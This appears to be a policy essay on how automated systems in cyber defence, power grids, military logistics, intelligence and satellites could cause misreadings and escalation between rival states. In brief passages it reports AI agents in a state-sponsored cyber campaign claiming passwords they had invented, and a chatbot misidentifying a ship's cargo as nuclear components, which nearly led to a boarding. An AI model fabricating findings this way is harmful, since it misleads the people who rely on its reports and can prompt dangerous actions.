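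In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Lennart Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to make conflict between states milder. He argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI is good at detecting and poor at deceiving. The best-defended targets also have the most data for a defensive system to learn from. States should therefore fail more often when they attack each other's important networks, and use cyber operations less. Small organizations that cannot afford good defences would be worse off.

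He tests this on the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work. They attacked about 30 targets and got into only a few. The agents relied mostly on well-known tools and sometimes claimed to have passwords they had made up.

Later events have weakened part of Maschmeyer's April 2026 argument. He believed that current AI models inherently struggled with original work, but a few months later OpenAI's models exploited numerous previously unknown flaws. In August, Taiwan announced that it had suffered a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted attack and that it suspected China-linked groups. *AI-Cyber Operations* cites an Israeli company's finding that agents handled everything in that attack from the first survey of government systems to the theft of data. Maschmeyer's point about deception is less affected, because breaking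 in is a different skill from staying hidden inside a well-defended network for months.

Maschmeyer also makes an exception to his main conclusion, and the exception matters more for crises. If attacks become harder, a state may save its effort for a single dramatic strike, which he thinks would raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. Better defences could then reduce the number of incidents but make a larger share of them dangerous.

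MalwareTech doubts that attackers have become as fast as security companies claim. Automated attacks are decades old and mostly hit easy targets. State espionage and targeted ransomware do the most harm to particular organizations, and in those attacks people still carry out most of the movement through the network. The average time attackers take to reach a second machine has been falling steadily since before ChatGPT appeared, so AI is not an obvious cause. MalwareTech also considers attacks by AI agents extremely rare, but that view is harder to maintain since the US warned in December about agentic intrusions across government and critical infrastructure.

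Even if agents make attackers much faster, the defender needs to act within seconds only to protect its own machines. Once it has isolated the infected ones, an official can spend an hour or a week finding out whether the server the attack came from belongs to a hospital.

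## Automatic disconnection in power grids

Grid operators often have to act within a minute, because a power grid stores very little electricity and generators have to produce as much as customers use from one second to the next. Engineers have therefore long let equipment disconnect lines, power stations and customers without human approval. This equipment can also black out part of a neighbouring country.

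### Two seconds to 49 hertz

The large generators of continental Europe turn in step, at a frequency of about 50 hertz (cycles per second). When customers draw more power than the generators' turbines supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, which slow down. The frequency starts to fall at this rate:

rate of fall = f0 × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall in power, and S is the total capacity of the running generators. H, the inertia constant, is the energy stored in the spinning machines divided by S. It is measured in seconds because it is how long that energy could replace the generators' full output. The formula has a factor of 2 because stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its speed loses about 2% of its energy.

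If the nominal frequency f0 is 50 hertz, the inertia constant H is 5 seconds and the shortfall is 10% of capacity, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz a second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49 hertz in two seconds, which gives an engineer too little time to do much beyond reading the alarm.

This margin is shrinking because solar panels have no spinning parts. *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, projects that inertia will decline steadily between 2025 and 2040. If H were 2 seconds, the same shortfall would lower the frequency to 49 hertz in 0.8 seconds.

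### Relays, load shedding and border lines

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a set value. This protects the equipment, but the power then flows through other lines and may overload them. If a relay in country A disconnects a line that country B depends on, B can lose power even though its own equipment is working. B's engineers would need to know the relay's setting to judge whether the disconnection was justified.

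Load shedding disconnects customers when the frequency falls too far, to bring demand back down to supply. Each country sheds its own customers, but the shortage may have started in a neighbouring country. Factories in country B could stop because a power station in country A had failed, and B's ministers would probably hear about the stoppages before they heard about the power station.

Automatic protection on cross-border lines disconnects two grids that are losing synchronization, which can keep a collapse on one side from spreading to the other. To a country that imports electricity, the disconnection looks just like an embargo. If A supplies a tenth of B's power and the line between them opens, B faces the 10% shortfall in the example above. During the naval standoff, B's leaders could easily conclude that A was demonstrating that it could cut their power.

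### When the software defends the relays

An intruder who gains control of the relays can switch off equipment remotely. In a case study of this danger, Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a defence system that monitors a substation's network traffic and the readings its equipment sends to the control room. The system detects what look like malicious commands to the relays and rates them as a high-confidence threat. Within milliseconds, it isolates parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys for the intruder.

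In current practice, they write, software of this kind may usually act only on the data network and needs a person's authorization to change a relay's logic or switch physical equipment. So today's software could cut the data link between A and B, but not the power line, although the relays can still open the line by themselves. A fully autonomous system would choose its own response.

This is a thought experiment, described in the paper as "intentionally stylized", so it can't be used to estimate how often such software would go wrong. It does show why acting only on the network can still cause harm. The software may block or reroute traffic that belongs to an operator across the border, as in the example of A and B, and an operator without readings cannot correct an overload before a relay does. A could not explain the act immediately, because its engineers would first have to reconstruct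 from the logs what the software had done.

### The split of 8 January 2021

Automatic protection split the European grid in two on the afternoon of 8 January 2021. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) traces the split to a substation at Ernestinovo in Croatia. Western Europe was cold, while the Balkans had electricity to spare because the weather was warm and some countries there had just celebrated Orthodox Christmas. About 5,800 megawatts were flowing north-west across what became the dividing line.

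Some of this power passed through a coupler, a connection between the two main conductors in the substation. Alarms had been sounding in the Croatian control room since about noon, but the operators, based on their forecasts, did not expect the flow to rise much further. The computer model that Croatia shared with its neighbours treated the two conductors as one, so it left out the coupler. After 14:00 the flow rose again. The operators were discussing what to do when a relay opened the coupler at 14:04:25.

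The power moved to nearby transformers, which disconnected. It then overloaded a line in Serbia. Within 20 seconds of that line failing, relays had disconnected every transmission line along a front from the Romania–Ukraine border to the Mediterranean.

The north-west was 5,800 megawatts short, and its frequency fell by 0.06 hertz a second. The south-east had a surplus of the same size, and its frequency rose by 0.3 hertz a second. By the formula, the south-east must have had about a fifth of the north-west's stored energy. The same disconnection is a much bigger shock to the smaller side, and that side's government may find it hard to believe that its neighbour was barely affected.

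Automatic systems disconnected about 1,300 megawatts of industrial demand in France and 400 in Italy because of an overload in a third country. The companies affected had agreed to this in their contracts. The frequency never fell below 49.74 hertz, and the two halves of the grid rejoined at 15:08.

The operators published initial information on the same day. By 28 January, Balkan Green Energy News' *Breakdown of Continental Europe synchronous area started in Croatia* (2021) had named Ernestinovo as the origin, and the final report followed in July. If the grid had split along a border between hostile states, the importing side would have lost 5,800 megawatts in cold weather and waited almost three weeks for a public explanation.

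### The Iberian blackout and the suspicion of an attack

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in about half a minute. The main steps come from the briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
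| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have opened |

High voltage caused this failure, so the inertia formula would not have predicted it. Inertia was above the recommended level that day, according to the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). Many power stations help to hold voltage down, so each one that disconnected to protect its equipment pushed the voltage up and made the next more likely to disconnect. The trading programs in 2010 formed a similar loop, though here the machines were all meant to support the same grid.

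Load shedding started as designed but could not help, because it corrects low frequency. It may have made things slightly worse, since lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. ENTSO-E's panel also found that many protection settings did not match the rules or the system's needs.

No generators had disconnected in Portugal by 12:33:18, but the country lost power moments later. Its prime minister stressed that the problem had started in Spain and announced an independent technical commission. A Portuguese government that distrusted Spain could have concluded from the same facts that the blackout was deliberate.

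According to Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), people in the street and some local politicians were talking about a cyberattack almost at once, and Prime Minister Sánchez said he was not ruling out any hypothesis. The day after the blackout, Red Eléctrica announced that it had found no intrusion into its control systems, but called this finding preliminary. Spain's High Court opened an inquiry anyway, and the intelligence service was due to take part in another.

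On 14 May the Spanish government ruled out an attack on the grid operator (Spain in English, *Spanish government rules out that a cyberattack caused nationwide blackout*, 2025). It had not yet ruled out an attack on the power stations or their control centres. On 17 June the Government of Spain (2025) presented the results of what it called the country's largest cybersecurity investigation. The more than 75 people who worked on it found no evidence of an attack at any level. ENTSO-E published its final report, with a full account of the causes, in March 2026.

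Red Eléctrica correctly denied within a day that an attack was responsible, but confirming this took seven weeks. Acton worried that operators would blame an attack to cover up their own failures. Red Eléctrica's denial was more credible because it gave up that excuse. The government's report later criticised the operator's planning of voltage control and the performance of power stations.

### Poland, where the attack was real

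On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, intruders damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. The report concludes that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped. At a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, security software automatically blocked a program meant to destroy data.

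In the control rooms, the attack on the farms had much the same effect as A's defensive program had on B. Operators stopped receiving readings, but the power kept flowing. They would have needed to inspect the equipment to tell sabotage from an overcautious defence.

The first report did not disclose all the damage. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that intruders had also shut down a steam turbine at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. Staff restored the turbine before anyone lost heating. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the intruders had got in.

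Politicians had spoken much sooner. Krychkovska and Oliynyk (2026), in *Poland came "very close" to blackout in December due to Russian cyberattack*, reported the deputy prime minister's warning on 13 January. Two days later Prime Minister Tusk denied that there had been any risk of a blackout, and the engineers' findings support him. In the Government of Poland's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), Tusk says that everything pointed to groups linked to the Russian services. But he conceded that there was no "hard evidence", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Polish PM sees a Russian trail in cyberattacks on Poland's energy facilities* (2026).

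At the end of January, CERT Polska connected the attackers' infrastructure to a group that analysts link to the FSB, Russia's security service. The Hacker News (2026) noted that two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had pointed to a different group with moderate confidence. On 13 July 2026, the European Union formally blamed the FSB's 16th Centre for sabotaging Polish heat and power plants (EEAS, *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union*). The statement accompanied sanctions over Russian cyber activity in general.

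| Event | First suspicion or explanation | Established cause |
|---|---|---|
| European split, 2021 | Croatian substation named within 3 weeks | Final report after 6 months |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Talk of a cyberattack the same day | Attack ruled out after 7 weeks; full causes after almost 11 months |
| Attack on Poland, 2025 | Deputy prime minister blames Russia by day 15 | Technical report after about a month; EU names the FSB after more than 6 months |

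In all three cases the governments had time to wait for more evidence. Power returned to nearly all of Spain and Portugal by the next morning, and in Poland it never failed. A government losing electricity during a military crisis would have to decide what to do based on the first day's evidence.

A disconnection in Poland, whether hostile or automatic, could also reduce the electricity supply to Ukraine, which is at war. Polskie Radio reported that Tusk wanted extra safeguards because Poland exports electricity to Ukraine and can import electricity from it in an emergency.

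### Inverters and the fear of a foreign switch

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. Many inverters connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can update them. European officials fear that a manufacturer, or a government able to give it orders, could use the same connection to switch off large numbers of inverters at once.

The European Commission has restricted EU funding for solar projects with Chinese-made inverters because of perceived risks of cyberattacks and blackouts, according to *Impacts of the EU inverter ban* (2026). In September it refused to delay the phase-out, which has a deadline of 1 November according to Euronews' *Frist 1. November* (2026). *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports that an expert group has since advised going further by limiting high-risk suppliers in every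 part of the solar market, including plug-in panels. The funding restriction does not affect inverters already installed on people's roofs.

No government is publicly known to have shut down another country's solar power in this way, and the cases above suggest that the effect would vary widely. The three large losses that began the Iberian collapse totalled only about 2,000 megawatts, but they hit a grid whose voltage was already rising. In Poland, the loss of 30 farms would not have threatened the grid. To cause a blackout, an attacker would have to control a lot of capacity or act when the grid was already unstable.

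A false alarm seems more likely. Inverters from one manufacturer may share software and a voltage limit, so thousands of them could disconnect in the same second without any command from abroad. Something like this may have happened on a small scale in Spain, where an inverter company told ENTSO-E's panel that small units, such as household solar systems, had disconnected as the voltage rose. If thousands disconnected during a crisis with the manufacturer's home country, officials would struggle to believe that the voltage limit alone was responsible.

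### Would enemies share the data?

Engineers usually work together to find the cause of a blackout, and they usually succeed. In 2021, five large grid operators confirmed the split in the European grid in a conference call, and others followed it on an alert system that Europe had introduced after an earlier split in 2006. The Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian operators then agreed on where to reconnect. Their countries had been at war in the 1990s, so a hostile past need not prevent such cooperation. The team investigating the Iberian blackout had 49 members, and according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, its two leaders came from grid operators that the blackout had not affected.

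Disturbances are also easier to verify independently in grids than in computer networks, because frequency is almost the same throughout a connected grid and anyone can measure it at a wall socket. Soon after the Iberian blackout, a Swiss professor's chart of frequency swings was circulating online. B could use its own instruments to check A's account of when the disturbance began, without trusting A's logs.

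But the instruments would not show why a relay opened. B would need the relay's settings and records to find out. ENTSO-E's 2021 panel recommended that neighbouring operators exchange their settings, which is sensible between partners, but an enemy could use them to work out how to make the relays open. Records are hard to obtain even between friendly parties. Spain's investigators, who were investigating companies in their own country, complained of contradictory and incomplete data and never received some of what they asked for.

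Saboteurs can also exploit automatic protection. Rzeczpospolita's *„Sami jesteśmy sobie winni”. O to chodzi w rosyjskich atakach hybrydowych* (2026) reports that unknown attackers caused a short circuit at a substation near Cologne, affecting five generating units. Suspicion fell on Russia, which may have used left-wing sympathisers. Even perfect relay records of such an attack would show only that the fault was real and the response correct, not who caused the fault.

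None of these investigations tested whether two hostile governments would accept the same technical account. Russia took no part in the Polish inquiry, and the other two were among partners legally required to cooperate. It seems plausible that A and B would agree on an explanation if their engineers already know each other and the outage is short. Agreement becomes much less likely once ministers have publicly called the outage an attack.

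A power line is also harder than a data link to restore quickly as a sign of good faith. If the two grids' frequencies have diverged, their operators first have to match them again, as they did in 2021. A could not do this alone, so B's engineers would need permission to talk to A while their government was still deciding whether A had attacked.

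## Supply movements, mobilisation and machine-read cargo

An army needs fuel, ammunition, spare parts and transport before it can attack, and it has to move most of them days or weeks ahead. Intelligence services watch these movements because they are hard to hide or fake. But if software repositions supplies because a forecast has changed, a rival may mistake this for preparation for an attack that nobody has decided on.

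### Why supplies give a plan away

Moving blood to a border is stronger evidence of preparation for war than moving fuel. Exercises burn fuel and wear out parts just as wars do, but refrigerated red cells keep for about six weeks, so a government that sends them to a border either expects casualties soon or is willing to throw them away. In late January 2022, Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister dismissed the report, but Russia invaded less than four weeks later.

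Software was already looking for such patterns by then. According to Fortune (2024), the American contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty, for a US government client. One correct forecast doesn't show how often the system would have predicted wars that never happened. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them.

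### How a forecast can look like a build-up

The best public catalogue of possible uses of AI in military logistics is *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. It lists 18 military tasks that come before anyone selects or engages a target, and two of them are logistical. One is supporting a deployment, where software could choose routes and transport, schedule personnel, recommend purchases, predict resupply needs from past use and warn when stocks run low. The other is monitoring people and equipment, where software could predict which parts will fail and how much ammunition a unit will need as its mission progresses.

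The catalogue covers uses of AI that experts thought feasible by 2023 or likely by about 2035, not uses that any army had adopted. Nearly every entry describes software that analyses, predicts or recommends, leaving the decision to a person. But Grand-Clément observes that AI is less visible in these tasks than in targeting, so it may be less controversial and more likely to spread. Her experts left open how much human control a "low-risk" task needs. Restocking a depot is about as low-risk as military work gets, but the risk rises if a rival is monitoring the trucks.

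To see what could happen without any decision to attack, take a standard rule for how much stock to hold:

stock target = d × L + z × s × √L

Here d is average daily use, L is the delivery time in days, s is how much daily use typically varies (its standard deviation), and z is how cautious the planner wants to be. The first term covers expected use until the next delivery arrives. The second is a reserve in case use is higher than expected, and its calculation assumes that one day's use doesn't affect the next.

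Suppose A's software applies this rule to a fuel depot near the disputed strait, with z set at 2. The numbers are again invented and are in tonnes and days.

| | Daily use (d) | Variation (s) | Delivery time (L) | Stock target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100 | 20 | 10 | 1,126 |
| Naval standoff | 150 | 60 | 20 | 3,537 |

The standoff raises daily fuel use by half, because A's ships patrol more. It also makes use less predictable and deliveries slower. The target more than triples, so the software orders about 2,400 extra tonnes of fuel to the coast, though nobody in A has changed any policy. If B answers the build-up with more patrols, A's ships will patrol more too, and the target will rise again.

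The movements can be even larger further back in the supply chain, a pattern business researchers call the bullwhip effect. Procter & Gamble noticed it in nappies. Babies used them at a steady rate, but distributors' orders swung widely and the company's own orders for materials swung even more, because each stage was forecasting from the orders of the stage below it. A chain of military depots could behave in the same way, and the big depots in the rear, with their railway sidings and tanker parks, are the easiest to see by satellite.

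How closely this would resemble preparation for war depends on what the software controls. If it handled only fuel, a careful analyst in B would notice that A had not called up reservists or opened field hospitals. But a program that had learned from past campaigns which supplies units need together might send fuel, spare parts and blood at once, which would look much more like preparation for war.

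Parts of this are already routine. Amazon obtained a patent in 2013 for sending goods towards customers before they order. In 2023 the US Air Force made a program called PANDA its official tool for predictive maintenance, which lets mechanics replace aircraft parts before they fail. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for an "AI-first" military. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the strategy includes decision support from campaign planning onwards. No armed force has publicly said that it lets software send large stocks towards a front without a person's approval. The more immediate risk is probably that an officer approves forty restocking orders a day and sees nothing unusual in any of them.

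Unlike the other domains, logistics gives A's officials time to notice the build-up and explain it or turn it round, because trucks take days to load and drive. They will do so only if somebody considers how the whole pattern would look to B, which is not normally a supply officer's job.

### Timetables in 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the usual cautionary example of governments losing control of their military preparations. Its main steps took about a week.

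| Date in 1914 | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | The Tsar approves general mobilisation, then withdraws the order that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser |
| 30 July | The Tsar approves general mobilisation again |
| 31 July | Germany gives Russia twelve hours to stop |
| 1 August | Germany and France order mobilisation, and Germany declares war on Russia |
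| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium |

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". The argument is roughly that each army feared being unready when its enemy was ready, so one mobilisation prompted the next, and that the plans were too intricate to carry out in part. When the Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, the generals objected that this would wreck any later mobilisation against Germany. The German plan was the most dangerous because it depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, which required seizing the Belgian rail junction at Liège within days. The German army therefore could not mobilise and wait at the frontier, as other armies in principle could.

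On this view, a mobilisation plan was a kind of program. Once a person started it, each step followed from the one before.

Marc Trachtenberg disputes this in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), arguing that the politicians understood that mobilisation meant war. As early as 1892, when a French general told Tsar Alexander III that mobilisation amounted to a declaration of war, the Tsar replied that he understood it that way too. On 29 July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, warned Sazonov that further Russian mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise, and that a European war could then hardly be prevented. Sazonov pressed for general mobilisation the next day because he had concluded that war was coming anyway. The German generals did not simply take over either, as Bethmann held them back until news of the Russian order arrived. In Trachtenberg's view, the pressure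 to move quickly mattered once leaders thought war was unavoidable, but it did not lead them to think so.

His case seems the stronger one on what leaders knew. The Tsar's reversal on 29 July is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody could stop mobilisation. A similar episode took place in Germany on 1 August, when the Kaiser, briefly hoping that Britain would keep France out of the war, asked for the whole army to go east. Moltke, the chief of the general staff, answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The general who had run the railway section was so offended that he later wrote a book to show that his trains could have taken more than half of the armies east by mid-August. The timetable was less rigid than Moltke believed, or than he wanted the Kaiser to believe.

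Part of the timetable argument still holds. Leaders can fully understand an order and still have too few others to choose from. Sazonov, for example, had no workable way to threaten Austria-Hungary without also threatening Germany. Modern planning software should help with this problem because it can recalculate a deployment in minutes.

But Trachtenberg's objection raises another problem for automated logistics. Russia's mobilisation was dangerous because everyone agreed about what it meant, and Germany read it correctly. A restocking program's orders carry no such meaning, but B may read one into them. These orders are more like the measures that Russia began on 26 July under the name of a "period preparatory to war", such as recalling troops to their barracks and readying the frontier fortresses. German observers soon reported them. Even with a century of hindsight and the Russian archives,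 historians still disagree about whether those measures were precautions or the start of mobilisation.

### Counting lit windows

In 1981 the Soviet Union began a programme to collect signs of a coming attack systematically, called RYaN from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, believed that the United States might be preparing a surprise nuclear strike, and Soviet intelligence officers abroad received lists of things to watch. Instructions sent to London in February 1983 told officers to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings at night, monitor blood donor centres, and report any rise in the price paid for blood, although British donors are not paid. The defector Oleg Gordievsky later published these instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew.

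Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said that he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fear. A list made up only of warning signs tends to have this effect. As in the example of the severed data link, a sign is informative only if it would be rarer without a plan to attack, and nobody had established how many windows were lit at the Ministry of Defence on an ordinary night.

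The KGB also had a computer model that weighed some 40,000 factors to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength, according to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (released in 2015). Moscow considered 60% safe, but by 1984 the model reportedly gave 45%. Worried leaders can cite such a figure with more confidence than an officer's opinion, even though the model's weights are based on the same opinions.

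RYaN was running when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in early November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise ended an autumn of manoeuvres that included flying 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its officers an urgent telegram during Able Archer that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and armed some of them with nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. The risk of such misreadings is one reason states now notify each other of large exercises.

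How close this came to war is disputed. The advisory board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", and that Perroots had acted on instinct rather than guidance. But a US intelligence estimate of May 1984 had found that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. Simon Miles reaches a similar view from Warsaw Pact archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that Soviet-bloc intelligence knew the exercise was only an exercise and that RYaN was still being built.

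There is good evidence that the Soviet alert was raised, but the evidence that anyone in Moscow came near to ordering a strike is thin. Much of the more alarming account rests on Gordievsky, who saw the KGB's side of events from London. Still, it matters that Perroots was free to do nothing, because if American rules had matched each Soviet alert automatically, the Soviet side would have received the kind of sign that RYaN existed to find.

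### Software that tracks armies

Companies now sell some of the intelligence that the KGB once needed a network of officers to collect. In April 2026, five weeks into the American war with Iran, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* described companies that use AI to combine satellite images with the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. One of them, Hangzhou-based MizarVision, holds a certificate required of suppliers to the Chinese military. Images credited to it showed how many aircraft, and of what types, were gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar before the first strikes, as well as the passage of two carrier groups. Another Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, said it had tracked more than 100 US warships and recorded over 100,000 movements in a few days around the start of February.

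These are largely the companies' own claims, and Jing'an deleted its most striking one, a supposed recording of a radio exchange between two American stealth bombers. US officials doubted that it could have intercepted one. MizarVision also says it watched the American build-up against Venezuela months before US forces captured President Maduro, yet The Philadelphia Inquirer cites analysts who think the operation surprised Beijing. Both may be true. Counting ships and aircraft shows what a country could do, and Beijing may have had the count and drawn the wrong conclusion, or MizarVision's count may never have reached the people who needed it.

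The recent record could also bias such systems. The build-ups near Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran all ended in military action, so software trained on them would readily classify the next one as preparation for an attack. It would have fewer well-documented examples of forces that gathered and then withdrew without attacking.

Anyone with a modest budget can now try this. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who was building a tool with its Claude models to identify and track US naval positions from public information. In a crisis between A and B, a private firm could therefore post its own interpretation of A's fuel deliveries online, and B's ministers would have to answer the public's questions about it before their analysts had finished their own assessment.

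### The cargo that was not there

Military forces have already moved because a machine misread a cargo. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

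By their account, as Schuler relays it, the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other. Commanders treated it as a normal report and prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board.

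Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found that the identification came from a chatbot and was wrong, and stopped the operation. The ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The whole account comes from four people whom CNN did not name. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going. It is also not public whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. In Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), a Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied the account. The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports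 or alleged operational plans and affirmed the department's commitment to rigorous verification. China had not commented.

The claim that a boarding would have led to war is one source's opinion, and a precedent points the other way. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, which shows that analysts could misidentify a Chinese cargo without AI. China was furious and demanded an apology, Washington refused, and the matter ended there. But in 1993 both sides had agreed to an inspection in a neutral port, and there was no war nearby. Someone would have been much more likely to get shot if armed Americans had dropped onto a Chinese ship's deck in the middle of the Iran war.

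People asked for the analysis, passed it on and ordered the operation, so this was not an automated response in the sense used here. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision, so it counts against the idea that having a person in the chain is enough. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, sees a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output and overlook problems it has not flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford wargaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

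The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. People tend to check a rough answer from a chatbot, but they are more likely to trust the same answer in the usual format because sound reports have looked like that before. The Maritime Executive, citing CNN's sources, reports that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no common standard for catching them. If so, the officials who rechecked this report, with aircraft already in the air, did so on their own judgement, much as Perroots had.

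A Chinese company tracking American flights that day could have correctly concluded that US forces were converging on a Chinese vessel, whatever the ship was carrying. Analysts in Beijing could not have worked out from the flight data that the reason was a chatbot's mistake.

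## Satellites that manoeuvre or jam automatically

Anyone with good radar can predict a coasting satellite's path days ahead, so rival governments notice when one changes course. They cannot see why it did, and often no person made the decision. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, for example, together change course automatically more than a thousand times a day to avoid collisions.

### From a radar track to a burn

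Collision avoidance starts with tracking. The US military uses radars and telescopes to track nearly everything in low orbit more than about 10 centimetres across, partly so that it can tell satellites from incoming missiles. Operators can add their own predictions of where their satellites will be, including planned thruster burns. Software then compares the predicted paths and lists the close approaches. In a handbook for operators, NASA (2026) warns that these results can be out of date. If an operator waits until noon to submit a prediction based on midnight data, and screening takes eight hours and analysis two, the data are 22 hours old before anyone acts on them.

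The next step is to estimate the probability of a collision. If the tracking error is the same in every direction, a reasonable approximation is:

P ≈ (R² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here d is the predicted miss distance, R is the combined radius of the two satellites, and σ is the typical error in their predicted relative position. Suppose R is 10 metres and d is 300 metres.

| Tracking error (σ) | Collision probability | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
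|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 in 3 billion | No | No |
| 100 m | 1 in 18,000 | No | Yes |
| 300 m | 1 in 3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 km | 1 in 2 million | No | Yes |

As the bottom row shows, very poor tracking lowers the probability the formula gives, because the satellites could be almost anywhere. A low figure may therefore only mean that nobody knows where they are.

The last two columns use real thresholds. SpaceX (2026) told American regulators in July that Starlink satellites move when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. It gave the industry standard as 1 in 10,000, which is also NASA's usual threshold for moving uncrewed spacecraft. SpaceX's threshold is more than 300 times lower, so its satellites make many moves that a public agency would consider unnecessary.

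If the collision probability is over the threshold, the software plans a burn. A small burn is enough if it comes early, because changing a satellite's speed by one centimetre a second shifts it about 500 metres along its orbit in five hours. The operator then publishes the new path so that others can repeat the calculation. SpaceX publishes its satellites' paths every hour.

Starlink satellites made 207,152 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* puts the total for the year at over 355,000.

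*Stargaze*, SpaceX's description of its tracking system, defends the automation with a case from late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite made an unannounced burn that cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite reacted within an hour of the system detecting the change. SpaceX argues that requiring human approval might have made this impossible. This argument is doubtful for a single encounter, since a duty officer with hours to spare can approve a burn in minutes, but it is much more convincing for the whole network, where somebody would have to approve a burn every 76 seconds. Public agencies also want to reduce this workload, and ESA's *CREAM* (2025) describes a European system that had reached testing on the ground and in orbit.

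### When both satellites can move

The calculation assumes that the other object will keep to its predicted path. This works for debris, but an active satellite may also have software that moves it to avoid collisions. If satellites from A and B are due to pass 50 metres apart and each raises its orbit by 300 metres, they will still pass 50 metres apart.

Operators can prevent this by agreeing on who moves. When another operator's satellite is crossing Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually agrees that the other satellite will move well before the encounter and that Starlink will deal with any risk that remains shortly beforehand. Without such an agreement, Starlink nearly always gives way. Other satellites moved for it fewer than 20 times in the six months. NASA has also tested coordination between its Starling satellites and Starlink's, both of which manoeuvre autonomously.

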